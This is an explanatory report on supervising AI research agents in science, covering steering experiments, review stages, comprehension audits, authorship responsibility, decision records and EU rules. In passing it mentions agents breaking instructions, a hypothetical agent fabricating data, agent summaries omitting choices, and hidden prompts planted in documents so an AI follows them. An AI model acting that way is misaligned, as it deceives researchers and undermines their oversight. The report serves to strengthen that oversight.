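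The scientist, who had experience modelling proteins, directed the agents towards learning the effects of mutations directly from the measurements, whereas the autonomous run mainly combined scores from existing models. Subject knowledge ought to help with this sort of choice, but the experiment is weak evidence that it did, because it compared only one model steered by one scientist with one autonomous model. The difference between these two models is statistically significant across the 217 datasets, but steering might not do better again with another scientist, and a second autonomous run might have found the better method by chance.

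The gap is also small. A general coding agent running in a loop on Claude Opus 4.6, with no scientist, reached 0.530. A convincing test of steering would need several scientists and many runs of each kind.

In X-ray experiments by Luthra and colleagues, one scientist supervised VISION-CC, a system in which a lead agent passes tasks to specialised agents. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but sent 58% to 72% of the messages that mainly proposed an idea, depending on the experiment. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, it was the scientist in just over half of the cases. Between 48% and 61% of the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code, compared with 36% to 45% of the lead agent's.

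The scientist found some errors by looking at plots. In one case, the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist noticed that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. An agent then found a fault in the code that made the program ignore the setting, so confirming it had not been enough. On another occasion, the scientist saw the measurements drifting towards the wrong kind of crystal structure.

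Agents caught most of the errors. The scientist's corrections of the agents' work made up 8% to 18% of all corrections. The agents also corrected the scientist, who had named the wrong data folder and once gave a value that was off by a factor of ten. A harness should therefore check a person's instructions against the files too. We can't tell from these results how the experiments would have gone without the scientist, and another scientist at another instrument might have worked quite differently.

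Even with this kind of supervision, the autonomous approach saved time. Setting up an autonomous experiment took one scientist about two hours, whereas a basic one had previously taken about six hours and typically needed three experts. When the scientist requested a change to the experiment, the median time to the first measurement under the new settings was 22 minutes.

These delays were short because the scientist was there to answer. If the agent in the blood pressure study finishes cleaning the data at 7 p.m. and the researcher replies at 9 a.m. the next day, the study loses 14 hours. Overnight, the agent could prepare one dataset without the patients with missing readings and another with the gaps filled in. As long as it doesn't run the regression on either, the researcher can still choose between them without knowing the result.

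A stop between stages helps only if the researcher sees the choices that matter. A message like "Cleaning complete, 1,000 patients remain" makes it easy to approve the work without checking it. A useful summary would give the number of patients each rule removed, list the alternatives the agent considered and show a few of the excluded records. The harness should produce the counts with code, since an agent's own summary may leave out a choice the agent didn't realise it had made.

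### Which decisions need a person

Luthra and colleagues suggest leaving operational checks to ordinary software wherever possible and keeping people for safety-critical actions and matters of judgment. For the blood pressure study, the division could look like this:

| Decision | What a person has to judge | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| The question | whether a phone appointment counts as a visit | whether every row has a permitted type of visit |
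| Exclusions | whether a reading of 240 is an emergency or a typing error | how many patients each rule removes |
| Choice of analysis | why some patients come more often than others | whether the regression contains the agreed variables |
| When to stop | whether another regression answers a new question or only looks for a better p-value | how many regressions the agent has run |

The choice of analysis shows most clearly why the middle column needs someone who knows the subject. Doctors tend to call patients back when their blood pressure stays high, so more visits may go with higher blood pressure even if every visit helps. Adjusting for the starting value removes only part of this problem, because doctors also react to readings taken during the year. A regression run without errors would still give a misleading answer. Counting rows or comparing hashes could not reveal the problem, but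 a doctor would probably raise it at once.

Software is better than people at everything in the right-hand column. For example, it counts the rows every time. A researcher who spends the review counting rows has less attention left for asking why patients come back.

Scientists seem to want a similar division. In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and scientific tools, reports on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many would let agents process large datasets, write code, and handle documentation and administrative work. Several checked AI answers against the original publications and worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 grouped the scientists' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

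The 17 interviewees came from a network Ai2 had built through an earlier survey, and are too few to show how common a view is. But their concerns go well beyond wrong answers. By their standards, an agent's work would be unacceptable if it opened confidential files without permission, even if it produced the right coefficient.

Some interviewees also worried about losing the expertise they need to supervise AI. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. A researcher who has never written code to join two tables may not think to ask how many rows the result should have.

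Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this understanding with comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. Someone has to understand each key aspect, but no single person has to know everything. Together, they must thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally. If they fail, that work stops until they can explain it, and repeated failures lead to stricter consequences.

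The proposal is for companies that develop frontier AI, but a research group could adopt it with little effort. A colleague could pick one exclusion rule in the blood pressure study and ask the researcher why it is there and how many patients it removed. Whether such audits reduce errors is unknown. The best support Bodkin and colleagues offer is a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. That result suggests that researchers who expect questions could check work more carefully before approving it.

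### Who answers for the agent's work

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, *Frontiers in Genetics*, 2026) argues that scientists who use agents must, as authors, oversee the agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer for the research after publication. Answering for it includes explaining the methods to other scientists, sharing data and code, correcting the paper if necessary and responding to allegations of misconduct.

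They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop causes the damage, but the parent, who had a duty to supervise the child, answers for it. An agent can likewise cause a false result, but in their view current agents can't be morally responsible for it, because such agents lack moral understanding and any inner motivation to do their duty. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about this and that future systems might be different.

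People usually compare an agent to a student. Resnik and colleagues advise treating it like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who will make mistakes and need criticism. They would hold the scientist responsible when an agent fabricates data, because otherwise nobody would be. This may seem harsh, since a professor isn't usually held fully responsible when a student fabricates data. But the student can face questions and lose a degree, whereas an agent can't take over any of the scientist's responsibility.

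Holding someone responsible for correcting an error is easier to justify than blaming them for missing it. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct if someone acted recklessly, even without intent. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. They also note that a misconduct case over something an agent did would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

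The faulty join shows how hard that line may be to draw. A researcher who submitted the report without opening any file would have a poor defence. One who read the scripts and checked the exclusions but overlooked the clinic column made the sort of mistake researchers have always made in their own code. A researcher who clicked through 100 approvals falls between the two. The log would contain a human approval for every step, but it would be weak evidence that anyone had reviewed the work.

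Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI can't answer for a paper but argues that science doesn't require this of its authors. Journals could drop the requirement, keep it and substantially change their practices, or ask each author to answer only for their own intellectual contribution. This is a fair point about large collaborations, where a statistician often can't defend the laboratory work. But a colleague usually can defend it. If the agent joined the data and nobody checked the join, no listed author can defend that part of the paper.

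Another objection is that some papers may have no eligible author. If an agent does nearly everything and a person suggests a few changes to the draft, that person hasn't contributed enough to be an author. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should then contribute more. They would rather have a person involved from early on and at crucial decision points, though a person could still audit the data or reproduce the analysis at the end.

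They expect complaints that this much oversight defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. They accept the loss of speed for now because agents still make mistakes and break instructions. But they think some routine work, such as screening molecules, might eventually become highly automated.

### From disclosure to a decision record

Most journals handle AI through disclosure. The norms in *AI and authorship* explicitly cover "analytic agents" and require authors to name the tool, its version, its provider, the period of use and the tasks. Human authors are solely accountable for the content, and they must verify the code and statistical claims as well as the text.

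A statement such as "we used Claude Code to analyse the data" would meet much of this requirement, but it wouldn't help a reader find the faulty join or learn who decided to drop the patients with missing readings. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, an analysis of bioRxiv preprints, found that papers that disclose AI use don't reliably share their code or data, even when they name the tool and describe its purpose.

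Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*) that researchers should keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped, so that others can check those choices later. One reason Trattner gives is that AI now helps researchers decide what to study, before there is any result for a reviewer to examine.

UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes TRACE, an open-source protocol that runs alongside an AI tool and keeps a similar record. Five research projects at UC Berkeley have adopted it. For each methodological decision, TRACE records whether a person or the AI proposed it, whether the AI was asked for a proposal, and whether the proposal was accepted, revised or rejected. *Disclosure is not documentation* recommends a record that also covers the model, the type of input, how people verified the output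 and how they protected private data.

For the decision about missing readings, an entry that builds on these proposals could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | how to treat patients without a later blood pressure reading |
| Proposal | drop them |
| Proposed by | the agent, without being asked |
| Alternative | fill in the missing readings |
| Outcome | revised: fill them in, and report the other version too |
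| Decided by | the researcher |
| Reason | patients who feel well may skip the final reading |
| Results known at the time | none |
| Evidence | the step in the trace and the count of missing readings |

The field on known results may be the most valuable, because it distinguishes a choice made on medical grounds from one made after seeing the p-value. The harness should fill it in from the order of events in the trace, since a researcher could easily misremember. A reviewer could read ten such entries in a few minutes.

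Such a record covers only what someone recognised as a decision. Nobody decided to leave the clinic column in the table of counts, so the record would have no entry for the join. The record complements the automatic checks but can't replace them.

Documentation also takes work. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use of a language model can produce hundreds of prompts. Collecting them, removing private material and organizing them may take many hours, which could tempt otherwise honest researchers to hide their use of AI altogether. This is a strong argument against asking authors to assemble every prompt afterwards. It is a weaker argument against a short record that software keeps during the run, although someone still has to write down the reasons.

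Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, adds that nobody can enforce disclosure, that it makes reviewers suspicious of honest authors, and that editors have to check the evidence anyway. Turner reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require AI disclosures but still expects authors to use the methods section to describe AI used in the research itself. Even without a disclosure requirement, then, the authors would clearly need to report an agent that ran the whole blood pressure analysis.

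### The European Commission's guidelines

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (third version, 2026), researchers remain ultimately responsible for scientific output, and AI systems can't be authors or co-authors. Researchers should report any substantial use of AI, which includes interpreting data and developing hypotheses but not basic help with editing. They should also take into account that the same input can produce different outputs, and aim for reproducible, robust results.

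The guidelines don't mention AI agents. Their typical case is a researcher who enters a prompt and evaluates the reply, so they give no advice on approvals, stops between stages or which actions an agent may take alone. The closest passage is a footnote on human oversight, drawn from older EU ethics guidelines. It says that human intervention in every decision cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable". It lists two alternatives, in which people either intervene in the system's design and monitor its operation, or oversee its overall activity and decide when to use it.

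Researchers should not give other people's personal data to an external AI system without consent or another lawful basis, but an agent can easily do so by accident. If a script prints the first five rows of a patient table, the harness sends those rows to the model, which often runs on a company's servers. An auditor who discovers this after the run can't take the data back, so the researcher has to deal with this before the agent starts, for example by removing names and patient numbers or by using a model that the hospital hosts itself. The European Commission recommends the second option to research organisations.

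According to the European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*, the latest revision of the guidelines also warns about hidden prompts, which are instructions that someone conceals in a document so that an AI system will follow them and a human reader won't notice. The guidelines raise this mainly for funders who receive applications, but an agent that downloads a dataset and reads its documentation could run into the same problem.

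### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but its rules on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify clearly how much they have to understand.

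Most research analyses fall outside these rules, because analysing data for a paper isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The blood pressure study would normally have no duty under Article 12 to keep a log, though data protection law still applies to the patients' records. Article 2 also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but this doesn't cover a general coding agent such as Claude Code, which people use for all kinds of work.

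The position could change if the hospital turned the analysis into software that recommends how often a patient should come in. Such software may count as a medical device, and an AI system that is part of a regulated device can be classed as high-risk. The research exemption would no longer apply, because the system would be used for patient care.

The 2024 text of the Act set the deadline for these rules at 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital planning such a tool should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act.
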